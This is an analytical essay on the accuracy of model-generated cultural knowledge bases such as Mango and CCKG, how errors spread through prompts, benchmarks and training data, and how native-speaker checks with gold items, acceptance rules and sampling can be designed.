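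The labels are fairly reliable. One person reviewed 99 claims that GPT-4.1 nano had compared with Wikipedia, 33 of them labelled true, 33 false and 33 unverifiable. The reviewer judged 37 true, 24 false and 38 unverifiable, so the model had labelled too many claims false. The unverifiable share varied by subject. In articles about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, 35.1% of the claims by another model, Llama 3.3 70B, were unverifiable, a higher share than in those about Ancient Babylon or the US civil rights movement.

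Cultural norms would probably produce even more unverifiable claims, because websites have little reason to list customs that don't exist. No page is likely to state that Bhutan has no tradition of wearing Khyenkhor Robes or that Guntur has no market called Uppala Kambam. A check would therefore tend to class an invented norm as unverifiable, along with real village customs that nobody has written about. It could find only 1% of a cultural knowledge base's entries false even if many of the customs were invented.

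The method would also work poorly on general statements. It compares each claim with text, so a travel guide's remark that people in Japan do not tip would be enough for the tipping entry to count as true, whatever share of people actually tip. The extraction step also leaves out opinions and hedged claims, so many of CCKG's assertions about what people "might" or "will likely" do would never be checked.

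For many norms, the best evidence is people's own judgments. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) argues that testing models on differences between societies requires judgments of the same behaviours from people in many societies. For example, a survey might ask people in each country how appropriate it is to laugh at a funeral. The answers give a share or an average for each country, which could confirm or refute an entry even if no web page mentions the norm. However, surveys are too expensive to run for each of Mango's 167,396 entries.

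Asking one or two native speakers is much cheaper than running a survey. They can usually tell whether a ceremony exists, but may be poor judges of how many people approve of a behaviour. The same paper cites a study in which language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most of the human participants.

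## What goes wrong when the entries are used as ground truth?

Most of the evidence that cultural knowledge bases are useful comes from experiments that add entries to a model's prompt and measure whether its output improves. These experiments are easy to misread because a reply can score better on every published measure and still describe a custom that doesn't exist.

### Entries in prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mango with GPT-3.5, Mistral Medium and Google's Bard. GPT-3.5 wrote short scenes between two people from different cultures, such as an Englishwoman making tea with a friend in China, along with the first few turns of their conversation. Each model then wrote the next reply for 100 scenes, once with up to two Mango entries in the prompt and once without. Three crowd workers compared each pair of replies, shown in random order, on naturalness, consistency, specificity, cultural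 sensitivity and overall quality.

For all three models, the workers significantly preferred the replies written with Mango entries, which they found more specific and more culturally sensitive. The advantage was smaller when GPT-3.5 wrote whole conversations. Workers preferred the version with entries 44.7% of the time and the version without them 40.7%. About half of the comparisons on cultural sensitivity were ties.

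None of the five criteria covers whether the reply is true, and an invented detail makes a reply more specific just as a real one does. In the birthday conversation between Ali and Hiroshi, all three judges found the reply about a shrine visit and fortune-telling more specific. The Mango entry about "symbolic rituals" mentions neither. GPT-3.5 added both, so even if the entry is accurate, it doesn't support Hiroshi's advice. The experiment provides no evidence on whether the entry is accurate, and only 40.9% of the workers called themselves very familiar with the cultures they were judging.

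A true entry can also lead to bad advice if it doesn't fit the scene. In another example, Carlos from Argentina greets Jihoon, a new friend in Korea, with a pat on the back. The closest match in Mango is an irrelevant entry about beckoning with the palm facing down. The second closest describes a gentle pat as a common sign of encouragement in South Korea. A model could easily predict from the second entry that Jihoon will welcome the greeting, although it covers neither greetings nor people who have just met.

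The choice of scenes also favours Mango. GPT-3.5 wrote both the scenes and the entries, and the researchers kept only scenes that were similar enough to a Mango entry. If GPT-3.5 has never learned about a custom, it is unlikely to write either a scene or an entry about it, so the test can't reveal what Mango is missing. When the researchers compared Mango with Candle, whose entries come from web pages, workers preferred Mango overall in 46% of comparisons and Candle in another 46%.

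Tonga and colleagues tested CCKG more strictly, on questions that people had written for IndoCulture and for ArabCulture, a similar test covering 13 Arab countries. Each question describes a situation and offers three possible continuations, one of them correct, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 33%. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for twelve small open models prompted in English.

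| Change to the prompt | IndoCulture | ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|
| Five Mango entries | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Five CCKG entries in English | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| One CCKG path in English | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Five CCKG entries in Indonesian or Arabic | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| One CCKG path in Indonesian or Arabic | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Instruction to reason step by step, no entries | −3.8 | −4.6 |

Mango lowered the average score on ArabCulture, but the whole loss came from two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The other ten models gained about 0.9 points on average. Llama had the worst result, falling from 49.3% to 35.4%, barely better than guessing. But it fell even further, to 34.4%, when the researchers gave it no entries and told it to reason step by step, and it also did worse with every version of CCKG. Gemma showed the same pattern. Both models were probably reacting badly to any change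 in the prompt, so their scores are weak evidence about whether Mango's entries were true.

The gains are just as hard to interpret. The largest was on ArabCulture, where Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 49.3% to 59.6% after the researchers added CCKG entries in Arabic. Those entries come from the Arabic graph about Egypt, and few of its assertions are specific to that country. Facts about Egyptian customs are unlikely to explain a ten-point gain on questions about 13 countries. Countries in the region share some customs, and the examples of everyday life in Arabic may also have helped the model.

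An average gain can also hide new mistakes. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gain of 1.2 points means 12 more correct answers. The entries might have fixed 12 answers and spoiled none, or fixed 112 and spoiled 100. The second case would be much worse for a developer, because users would get 100 wrong answers that the model would have got right without the entries.

A placebo would help separate these explanations. Researchers could replace the entries with false ones of the same length and topic, written by native speakers who know the real customs. If the false entries raised scores as much as the originals, the gain would have come from the wording or the topic. Tonga and colleagues compared CCKG with Mango and with prompts that had no entries, but not with entries known to be false.

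The CCKG story experiment is better evidence that some of the content is sound, because two annotators per country rated how accurately each story reflected local traditions and norms, on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding one CCKG path raised the average score of English stories for all three models and all three countries, by about 1.1 points overall. Llama's stories about Egypt improved the most, from 6.3 to 8.7. For stories in Arabic, however, Llama's score did not change and Qwen's fell by 0.2. A high rating for a whole story also doesn't show that every detail is accurate, since a story can feel authentically Egyptian and still include a ceremony that nobody in Egypt performs.

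### Entries as answer keys

A false entry in a prompt affects the replies that draw on it, while one in an answer key affects the score of every model that takes the test. Developers may then choose or adjust their models based on those scores.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked the contents of such tests in Icelandic, a language with relatively little digital text. Three of the researchers read samples from twelve tests and labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last label covered wrong answers and very poor translations. The table shows seven of the tests. EuroEval and the Icelandic company Miðeind run the two public leaderboards for the language, and each uses its own translation of ARC, a set of American school science questions.

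| Test | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | Machine translation | No valid items among 250 |
| MMLU-IS | Machine translation | Under 10% valid, from only 28 items |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation with local names | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | Written by Gemini 1.5 Pro from Wikipedia | Under half valid |
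| IcelandicQA | Written by GPT-4o from Wikipedia, then corrected by people | Much better, with some errors |
| WinoGrande-IS | Translated and adapted by people | No severely flawed items |

MultiWikiQA-IS and IcelandicQA are the most useful pair to compare because a model wrote the questions and answers for both from Wikipedia articles, but people corrected only those in IcelandicQA. One MultiWikiQA-IS question asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. Its source article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and mentions nobody called Sigurjón, yet the answer marked correct is Salvör's parents. Different models wrote the two tests, so human correction may not explain the whole difference between them.

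Human involvement doesn't guarantee quality either. Belebele is a reading test that its creators describe as the work of expert translators, but surprisingly few of its Icelandic items were valid. In one question about places, the answer "Turkey" was translated as the Icelandic word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

These percentages can't be applied directly to cultural tests. The Icelandic tests cover subjects such as grammar, science and reading, and the labels don't separate bad language from false answers. The researchers also knew which tests were machine-made, which may have made them stricter. Still, a test in which readers found no valid items can circulate among developers, so they could easily miss a less obvious problem such as an invented wedding custom.

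One of their other examples is closer to an invented norm. *GAMBIT+*, a 2025 test of gender bias in tools that score translations, needed a masculine and a feminine version of each occupation. Icelandic mostly uses one masculine noun for everyone in an occupation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the translations and made up feminine nouns, including one for "writer". A newer Claude model then checked the translations and accepted 86.75% of the Icelandic pairs. As with the question about Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria, the test was built on a false assumption, and a model made up content to fit it.

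Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether such flaws change which model ranks first. An experiment in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) suggests that they can. The researchers took translation tests with sentences from Wikipedia and replaced the human-written reference translations with ones by a GPT model. In most cases, the translation systems then scored higher because their output was closer to the new references, even though they had not become better at translating. The ranking of the systems could also reverse.

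The same thing can happen with customs. Suppose a model writes a test of 1,000 questions with an answer key, and 100 of the answers are wrong. That 10% error rate is within the range that native speakers found in CCKG. Two other models then take the test. The first was trained on the key-writer's output and repeats most of its errors, while the second is more accurate about the cultures. The numbers in the table are made up.

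| | Shares the key-writer's beliefs | Knows the cultures better |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 900 questions with a correct key | 738 | 810 |
| Answers that match the key on the other 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Published score | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Real accuracy | At most 74.8% | 90.0% |

The better-informed model correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions whose key is wrong, but the test marks all 90 answers as mistakes. The other model scores higher because it repeats the errors in the key. A person who knew every custom would score 90%, while the model that wrote the key could score 100% by giving the same answers again. This evaluation is circular because its scores measure agreement with the model that wrote the key rather than knowledge of the culture.

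The problem is worse if the entries behind a test also go into the prompt of the model being tested. A developer who adds CCKG to a chatbot and then tests it on questions made from CCKG will see an excellent score, because the chatbot looks up the expected answers. The score would be just as good if every entry were false. Tonga and colleagues avoided this problem by using tests written by people.

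Putri and colleagues had native speakers and GPT-4 Turbo write questions in Indonesian and Sundanese from the same list of categories and concepts, then gave both sets to a range of models. The models generally scored higher on the GPT-4 Turbo questions.

Shared errors are probably not the main reason models scored higher on the generated questions. The gap between the two sets was narrower for OpenAI's own models than for weaker models, although sharing errors with GPT-4 Turbo should have helped OpenAI's models most. Correcting the mistakes in a sample of the generated questions also made little difference to the scores. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote easier questions. Given the concept "crackers", a person might ask about a particular Indonesian variety called *kerupuk rambak*, while the model asked what crackers are usually made of, which people could guess from eating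 other kinds of cracker.

A test written by a model can overestimate cultural knowledge even when its answer key is correct, because it tends to leave out local details, which a user in West Java would most need the model to know.

### Entries as training data

Training on synthetic cultural data can produce large gains. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* trained each culture's add-on on about 1,000 synthetic examples and tested it on CulturalBench questions about five countries. F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, rose for all five. The smallest gain was for Spain, from 58.3 to 66.7, and the largest was for Germany, from 30.3 to 62.9. People wrote and verified the CulturalBench questions, so these gains are decent evidence that the training taught the model some real cultural knowledge.

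But other results from the same paper show that scores can rise for reasons unrelated to customs. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in the format of the tasks, so the model trained on them also got practice at the tasks themselves. Its F1 for detecting Chinese spam rose from 43.3 to 63.5, though recognising spam takes little knowledge of Chinese traditions. On two tasks about hateful and offensive language in Arabic, the trained model averaged 57.2, while the original model averaged 56.3 with a prompt designed to draw out cultural context.

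If true data reliably produced better models, a developer could use a model's score to check the data. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested a version of this assumption in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. A model generated labelled examples for two tasks, sorting news by topic and identifying the sentiment of a text. The researchers used five methods to select 64 examples from this pool, added 64 examples with reliable labels to each selection, and trained a small classifier on each combination. The table shows results for three of the five methods, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

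| How the examples were selected | Labels judged correct | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The first 64 generated | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest quality rating | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Several checks for errors and shortcuts | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The selection with the most accurate labels did slightly worse than taking whatever came first. Across the eight combinations of task and language, the average rank correlation between label accuracy and F1 was only 0.04. The study is small and its scores are very low. Each method had only one training run, and a language model rather than a person judged the labels. Still, the study shows that a developer can't assume a set of synthetic norms is accurate just because a model trained on it scored well, though it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant in training data.

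Machine-written text can also enter training data without anyone intending it. A model writes a page that makes a claim, someone publishes it, and a later model learns from it. The later model repeats the claim, and anyone who searches for a source finds the original page. Small languages are especially vulnerable because they have few other pages.

Wikipedia, which developers widely use as training data, provides good evidence for the first part of this loop. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The Greenlandic edition was so poor that Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close it. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. In its statement, Meta-Wiki's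 *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee blames machine translators and newer AI tools for frequent nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

Larger editions have this problem too, but they have more people to deal with it. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organisation called OKA, which expects each of its translators to publish 5 to 20 articles a week using machine translation. Wikipedia's editors decided to block any OKA translator who received four warnings for unverifiable content within six months and then added more. At 20 articles a week, one translator would add about 1,000 a year, enough to double an edition of 1,000 articles, which may have nobody to issue the warnings.

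Such text is hard to filter out afterwards. *WETBench* (2025), a test of programs for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, found that no type of detector worked well.

These cases mainly involve bad translations, and in none of them has anyone traced a false custom from a model to a web page and into another model. The second half of the loop is therefore a reasonable worry for cultural knowledge bases, but it has not been documented. Still, it would undermine two safeguards. CultureAtlas relies on Wikipedia because human editors argue over its contents, but that helps little in an edition with hardly any editors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest searching the web for sources that support a generated entry, but the search could find a page that a model wrote.

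### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for these knowledge bases is that many groups have nothing better. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages are not supported by mainstream devices and software. Human-written resources are expensive. Putri and colleagues spent more than $3,000 on 2,997 questions, or about a dollar each. At that price, Mango, which cost Nguyen and colleagues $112, would have cost around $167,000.

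However, wider coverage is a weaker reason to use model-written entries for the groups that most need coverage, because few people have written about their cultures and models have less to draw on. An entry on a small community counts as coverage even if it describes nothing the community does.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that explicit entries are easier to control than the knowledge hidden inside a model. A chatbot without a knowledge base still draws on what it learned in training about tipping in Japan, and a developer can't easily see what that was or tell which parts affected a reply. When GPT-3.5 had Kenji thank John for his generous tip, there was no entry to correct. With Mango, a developer can see which entries went into the prompt, and a Japanese reader can ask for a bad one to be changed. But this advantage matters little if nobody who knows the culture reads the entries.

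Both teams warn that live products could reinforce stereotypes. Nguyen and colleagues add that people could deliberately use cultural knowledge to discriminate. They suggest using stereotype detectors to decide which entries a product should include, but these detectors wouldn't catch an invented custom that sounds harmless.

Putri and colleagues advise developers to use the questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch only for testing, preferably in the corrected version, and to publish the results next to scores on the human-written questions. Anyone comparing models could then see a large gap between the two scores. They offer some of their adapted questions for training but urge special caution with the Sundanese ones, because a model trained on them could learn the errors and pass them on.

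## How is a check by native speakers designed?

A human check of a knowledge base is usually either an audit, which estimates the share of bad entries but leaves them in place, or a filter, which removes them before anyone uses the knowledge base. Both need judges who know the culture, because an outsider who reads a fluent sentence about an invented ceremony can't tell that it is false. Researchers have to decide what to ask the judges, how to tell whether the judges are paying attention, how many of them must approve an entry and which entries they should read. Each of these choices can change the published error rate.

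### The CCKG protocol

For the CCKG audit, Tonga and colleagues recruited two judges for each of the five countries. Each judge had to be a native speaker of the national language, be proficient in English, have lived in the country for at least ten years, know its culture well and have two parents who were also natives living there. Judges needed at least a high school education, but all ten had university degrees, and three had a doctorate or a postdoctoral qualification.

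The researchers drew 50 paths from each graph and gave the judges every assertion in those paths. Two people judged each entry independently, a method called paired annotation. They answered yes or no to whether each assertion was correct and whether it was specific to the country. They also judged whether each path was coherent. The entries included five gold items, which have known answers and test whether a judge is careful. Each judge had to get at least four right. The judges worked for about three hours on average and were paid the country's minimum wage. The researchers averaged the two judges' answers but did not use them to remove any entries.

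| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | Misused words, text in the wrong language | Customs of people who speak another language at home |
| Ten years' residence | Judges who know the country mainly from books or visits | Customs of other regions, recent changes |
| Both parents native | Judges who learned the customs second-hand | Customs of immigrant families |
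| Two judges per entry | One person's slip or odd opinion | False beliefs that both judges hold |
| Yes/no questions | Plainly wrong entries | Partly true entries, the judge's own doubts |
| Five gold items | Most random clicking | Lack of knowledge, possibly a habit of saying yes |
| Pay by time | Some of the temptation to rush | Errors that take research to find |

These entry requirements are stricter than most. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a check that accepted people who had lived in the target country for five of the past 15 years. They also took a quiz with questions such as where the basketball player LeBron James is from, but nearly everyone answered correctly, so it can't have excluded many people. For *CulturALL* (2026), a multilingual test, the volunteer for Japanese was a Chinese national who had studied the language for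 ten years and lived in Japan for one. Such a person could correct the grammar of an entry about a Japanese funeral but might well not know whether the ritual it describes exists.

CCKG's residence rule doesn't specify which ten years count, so someone who emigrated at twelve would qualify. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, 95% of the 40 annotators for 22 Arab countries were living in their native country, and the rest had lived in the region for more than 15 years.

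Two people cannot be familiar with a whole country, even if they meet a residence rule. According to *IndoCulture*, Indonesia has more than 1,300 recognised ethnic groups and over 700 languages. That project recruited two people for each province it covered, while CCKG had two for all of Indonesia. CCKG's judges were also all graduates, who probably know less than average about farming rituals and village medicine.

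The judges had little time to look anything up. They had to answer two questions about each assertion and also rate 50 paths. The nine samples contained 327 assertions on average, so even without the paths, a judge had about 33 seconds per assertion if the three hours covered one graph, and about half that if they covered both of a country's graphs. That is enough time to recognise a familiar custom or reject an absurd one, but not to find out whether an unfamiliar ceremony exists in another province.

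Other projects have given judges more time. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers rated six models' answers to sensitive questions and wrote a reason for every rating. They spent an average of 25 minutes on each set of six answers, or about four minutes per answer. The written reasons, which averaged 46 words, make careless work easier to spot, but the whole exercise took about 2,000 hours.

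### Yes, no and unsure

A binary label, a yes-or-no judgment on one question, is quick to give and easy to count. Its main weakness is that a judge who doesn't know the answer has to guess. Suppose a judge reads 100 entries, recognises 72 as true and 8 as false, and has never heard of the other 20. With the same knowledge, the judge produces a published score of 92% by marking the unfamiliar entries true, or 72% by marking them false.

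If "unsure" were a third possible answer, the result would be 72 yes, 8 no and 20 unsure, and the researchers would know which 20 entries to show to someone else. Tonga and colleagues offered this option in their small stereotype audit but not in the main check.

The middle rating on a three-point scale can combine different kinds of doubt. On the scale that Nguyen and colleagues used for Mango, a worker might choose it because the sentence is unclear, because the custom is real but rare, or because the worker knows nothing about the country. A developer should reword the entry in the first case, qualify it in the second and find another judge in the third.

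Another option is to hide the claim from the judge. In *IndoCulture*, two people from the same province wrote questions with three possible answers, then answered each other's questions without seeing which one the writer had marked as correct. They could look things up. The researchers discarded every question that the second person got wrong, since its answer might be false or ambiguous. They then edited the rest and removed questions that were badly written, too easy or still ambiguous. Of 3,162 original questions, 2,429 remained after both stages.

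This design prevents people from simply agreeing with a plausible sentence. To check the tipping entry this way, researchers could ask a person in Tokyo what diners usually do after paying the bill, and only then compare the answer with Mango's. This takes longer than collecting a yes/no label, and somebody has to decide whether two answers in different words mean the same thing. If people chose from only three options, a random guess would still be right a third of the time.

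### Four questions instead of one

Mango's tipping entry contains two claims about Japan, that tipping is not common and that it can be considered rude. A judge who agrees with the first but doubts the second can't accurately answer a single yes/no question about the entry. Splitting it into two statements would solve that problem, but many entries are partly true in a less obvious way, because they are true of only some people.

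Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, measured how often people in India agree about everyday customs, both within and between regions. They asked five people in each of five regions 611 questions about everyday life, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five gave it in some form. This produced 1,630 answers out of a possible 3,055, so almost half the time a region had no accepted answer. All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 questions, but they shared the same answer for only 52 of these. When asked about games at harvest festivals, for example, people in South India named Jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, while people in Central India named kite flying.

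Suppose a knowledge base contains the entry "People in India fly kites at harvest festivals". A judge from Central India would probably answer yes and a judge from South India no, and neither would be wrong. Separate questions would show why their answers differ. Researchers would need to test the draft wording below before using it.

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Do people in your country do this today? | Yes, no, don't know |
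| Prevalence | Think of ten families you know who celebrate this festival. How many of them do this? | 0 to 10, don't know |
| Scope | Who does this? | Nearly everyone; only some regions, religions or age groups (please name them); don't know |
| Stereotype | Do people often say this about your group, whether or not it is true? | Yes, no, don't know |

The existence question is the one that detects invented norms. It includes the word "today" because a model can present an old practice, such as a barter economy in Kathmandu, as current. The "don't know" option matters most for this question, since a person from Mumbai can't be expected to know every ceremony in Assam.

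The prevalence question is about families the judge knows, because people are often bad at estimating what a whole nation does. One judge's answer is still weak evidence, since friends and relatives tend to live in similar ways. Madhusudan and colleagues collect independent answers and count how many match, which is a better method but needs more people.

A scope question lets researchers correct an entry instead of deleting it. If both judges name the regions they have in mind, researchers can rewrite the kite entry to be about Central India. *IndoCulture* included a simpler version, in which the second person marked whether each question was specific to the province. The share marked as specific ranged from 58.0% in West Java to 90.3% in South Sulawesi. CCKG's relevance question did not cover scope within a country, so a judge could answer yes for a custom practised on one Indonesian island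 and unknown in the rest of the country.

The stereotype question is about what people say, so a judge can answer yes even if the entry is false. *IndoBias* (2026), a bias test for Indonesian languages, used similar wording: "Do you agree that this sentence reflects a stereotype in Indonesia?" Harm needs a separate question, such as whether it would be insulting to assume this about a stranger.

Asking each judge four questions takes longer than asking one, but researchers can save some of that time by skipping the questions about prevalence and scope when the judge answers no to the one about existence.

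### What five hidden items can test

CCKG's rule was to get at least four of five gold items right. If a person has a probability p of getting each one right, the chance of passing is:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For someone who clicks at random, p is 0.5 and the chance is 6 in 32, or 18.75%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, it is 91.9%. The 90% figure is realistic for a careful person. In *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, two native speakers of European Portuguese answered 90.7% and 95.4% of the Portuguese questions correctly without seeing the answer key.

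Using more gold items better separates good annotators from bad ones, even if the pass mark stays at 80%. Liang and colleagues also used an 80% pass mark.

| Annotator | 4 of 5 needed | 8 of 10 needed | 16 of 20 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 18.75% pass | 5.5% pass | 0.6% pass |
| Right 70% of the time | 52.8% pass | 38.3% pass | 23.8% pass |
| Right 90% of the time | 91.9% pass | 93.0% pass | 95.7% pass |

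Five screening items exclude judges who click at random reasonably well, especially since a country's two judges would both pass by random clicking only about 3.5% of the time. The items are much worse at excluding mediocre judges, more than half of whom would pass.

A bigger problem is the annotator who says yes to everything. This person passes whenever at least four of the five gold answers are "yes", which could easily happen by accident because most entries in a knowledge base are true. If researchers drew five gold items at random from a collection in which 85% of entries are correct, at least four of the answers would be "yes" 84% of the time. Tonga and colleagues do not report how many of their gold answers were "yes", so it is unclear whether their test could catch such an annotator. Someone who always says yes raises the correctness score and approves the plausible inventions that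 the check should find.

Researchers can easily catch people who give the same answer every time by making at least two of the five correct answers "yes" and at least two "no". Anyone who always gives the same answer then gets at most three right and fails. Researchers can also look at the pattern of answers. Liang and colleagues flagged batches that showed "indiscriminate acceptance" or few edits, and sent them for manual review.

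Gold items also have to stay hidden. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns against putting a few of them in a large batch, because workers can identify them together and take extra care only on those items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes the same problem when researchers reuse a small pool of gold items. CCKG had two judges per country, so they were unlikely to identify gold items together. But only five of about 330 entries, or one in 66, were gold, so a judge whose attention lapsed for half an hour might not see any of them during that time. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), a study of references in the database Wikidata, made two of every six items gold. That provides much more evidence about each worker's reliability, but a third of the paid work produces no new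 labels.

Tonga and colleagues do not report who decided the gold answers. If the researchers wrote them without knowing the culture, a judge who knew it better could fail. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) recommends combining several people's answers when those people make mistakes. Researchers then shouldn't score the same people against the combined answers. *NepPlural* (2026), a collection of labelled Nepali comments about migration, used the majority label of three native speakers as gold. The annotators averaged 0.80 out of 1 against these labels, which they had helped to decide, and 0.75 when the researchers left each person's own labels out of the reference.

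Suitable gold items are hard to choose. *How Many Workers to Ask?* found that good and bad workers did almost equally well on easy tasks and differed mainly on harder ones, so a gold item such as "People in Japan eat with chopsticks" would reveal little about a judge's quality. But hard questions about culture often have no agreed answer. Altinisik and colleagues examined the 50 model answers on which their annotators disagreed most. Each had received both the lowest and the highest possible score, and in almost all cases both annotators gave a coherent reason. Gold items like these would penalize careful judges whose opinions differed from the expected answer.

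Invented norms written by local people could meet both requirements. Someone from Guntur could make up a market with a plausible Telugu name, and other residents could confirm that it doesn't exist. The answer would be certain but hard to guess for someone who knew nothing about the city.

### How many judges must approve?

A filter needs an acceptance rule, which sets how many judges must approve an entry before researchers keep it. The usual choices are at least one, most or all. CCKG had no such rule, because its researchers only averaged the judges' answers.

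Suppose three judges read each entry independently, and each approves 20% of false entries and rejects 10% of true ones. The "any" rule removes a false entry only if all three judges reject it. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, so 48.8% of false entries stay in. The table gives the results for the other rules, and for a collection that starts with 900 true entries and 100 false ones.

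| Rule | False entries kept | True entries lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 10% | 810 true, 20 false |
| Any of three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 899 true, 49 false |
| Most of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 875 true, 10 false |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 656 true, 1 false |

Adding judges can make a filter stricter or looser, depending on how their votes are combined. Under the "any" rule, which keeps an entry if at least one judge approves it, three judges let through more than twice as many false entries as one judge would, since each extra judge is another chance for a mistaken yes. The "all" rule, which requires every judge to approve, removes nearly every false entry but also more than a quarter of the true ones. True entries about local customs would probably be rejected most often, because at least one of three judges is likely not to know them.

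The best rule therefore depends on how people will use the entries. A wrong answer key penalises every model that gets the question right, so a test maker may accept losing 244 true entries to remove 99 false ones. Someone recording the customs of a small community would lose material that the project exists to collect. "Most" is a sensible default under these assumptions, and *SEA-NLI* used a majority vote for its labels.

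The figures for "most" and "all" are too optimistic if the judges share a false belief. Suppose one false entry in ten repeats a myth that everybody in the country accepts, and each judge approves about 11% of the other false entries. Each judge still approves 20% of false entries overall, but the "all" rule now keeps about 10% of them instead of 0.8%, and the "most" rule keeps about 13%. Adding judges from the same background would not catch such myths, but judges from different regions or generations might, and so might a historian.

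The number of possible answers also affects the rule. When two judges disagree on a yes/no question, there is no majority. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions that require several steps of reasoning, used a third annotator to decide such cases. With three judges and more than two possible labels, each judge can choose a different one. This happened for 23 of 500 items when annotators in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) labelled the kind of knowledge each question required, and the researchers left those items out of their counts. The *NepPlural* team had 72 such ties and sent them for a further decision.

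Researchers also need to be clear about what the judges are approving. In *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether models can find cultural errors, native speakers validate passages that someone has already marked as wrong. Their approval confirms an error, so a stricter approval rule would let more doubtful text pass as correct.

Human review can remove a substantial share of model-written material. Liang and colleagues collected descriptions of preferred and discouraged behaviour from travel sites, embassy advice and CultureBank, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword them. Two or three annotators per country then reviewed the part meant for testing and rejected 15.25% of the original English candidates. Experts rechecked a tenth of the annotated data. The 15.25% includes rejections for any reason, so it is not a rate of invented norms.

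### Google's check of the least-searched items

Checking every entry is expensive, so Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, checked only those they considered most doubtful. The team, mostly from Google, was building a collection of dishes, festivals, clothes, landmarks and other items from 29 countries. They generated part of it by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times for each country and category. They requested 30 new items each time and listed the ones it should not repeat, which gave up to 300 candidates per country and category.

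They then ranked the items in each list by popularity in web searches and sent the bottom 30% to three native annotators. Each annotator answered yes, no or unsure to whether an item belonged to the given category in their country's culture. They kept an item if at least one annotator answered yes.

The ranking is a good way to find things that don't exist, because an invented name such as "garuda puspa" should have very few search results and land near the bottom. But it does little to catch real things listed under the wrong country. The team's instructions give the Eiffel Tower as an example of something that is not a landmark in Italy. If Gemini had listed it there, the tower's popularity could have put it in the 70% that nobody checked. The same goes for a kimono on the list for South Korea. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked part may contain inaccuracies.

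The team chose the lenient acceptance rule to keep niche and regional items that many people in a country wouldn't know. That is a fair reason, since someone in Milan may never have heard of a dish from a Sardinian village. But annotators could already answer "unsure" about unfamiliar items, and the rule accepts an item with one yes even when two people are confident that it is wrong. A better rule would keep an item if somebody says yes and nobody says no, and send any conflict to a person from that region.

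An example with made-up error rates shows how the two choices work together. Say a list has 300 items, with 20 false ones among the 90 least searched and 10 among the other 210. If the judges make mistakes at the same rates as before, the "any" rule keeps about 10 of the 20. Nobody checks the 10 among the more popular items, so about 20 of the 30 false items remain after 270 judgments. Having one judge read all 300 items would take slightly more work and leave about 6 false items, but it would also remove about 27 true ones. Google's design removes hardly any true items. It suits a project meant to collect as many items as possible, where errors are tolerable, but it is a poor choice for producing ground truth.

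The team could have reduced the uncertainty by also checking a random sample of the popular items. The sample would have to be fairly large to be useful.

### Choosing the sample

If judges find nothing wrong in a random sample of 30 entries, nearly one in ten entries in the whole knowledge base could still be bad. When a share p of all entries is bad, the chance that 30 random ones are all fine is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. At the same 5% chance, the upper limit on p is about 3% for a clean sample of 100 and 1% for 300.

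Those limits assume that the judges recognise every bad entry. If they miss 20% of them, the limit for a sample of 30 with none flagged rises to about 12%. CCKG's stereotype audit flagged none of the 30 English entries about China, but this result is uncertain both because the sample is small and because the judges may have missed some stereotypes.

A simple random sample also reveals almost nothing about cultures with few entries. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 300 of Mango's 167,396 entries. The United States has 9,097 entries, so a sample of that size would include about 16 of them on average. Māori culture has 73, and the sample would have about an 88% chance of including none of them. Mango's average score therefore mostly describes the groups with the most entries.

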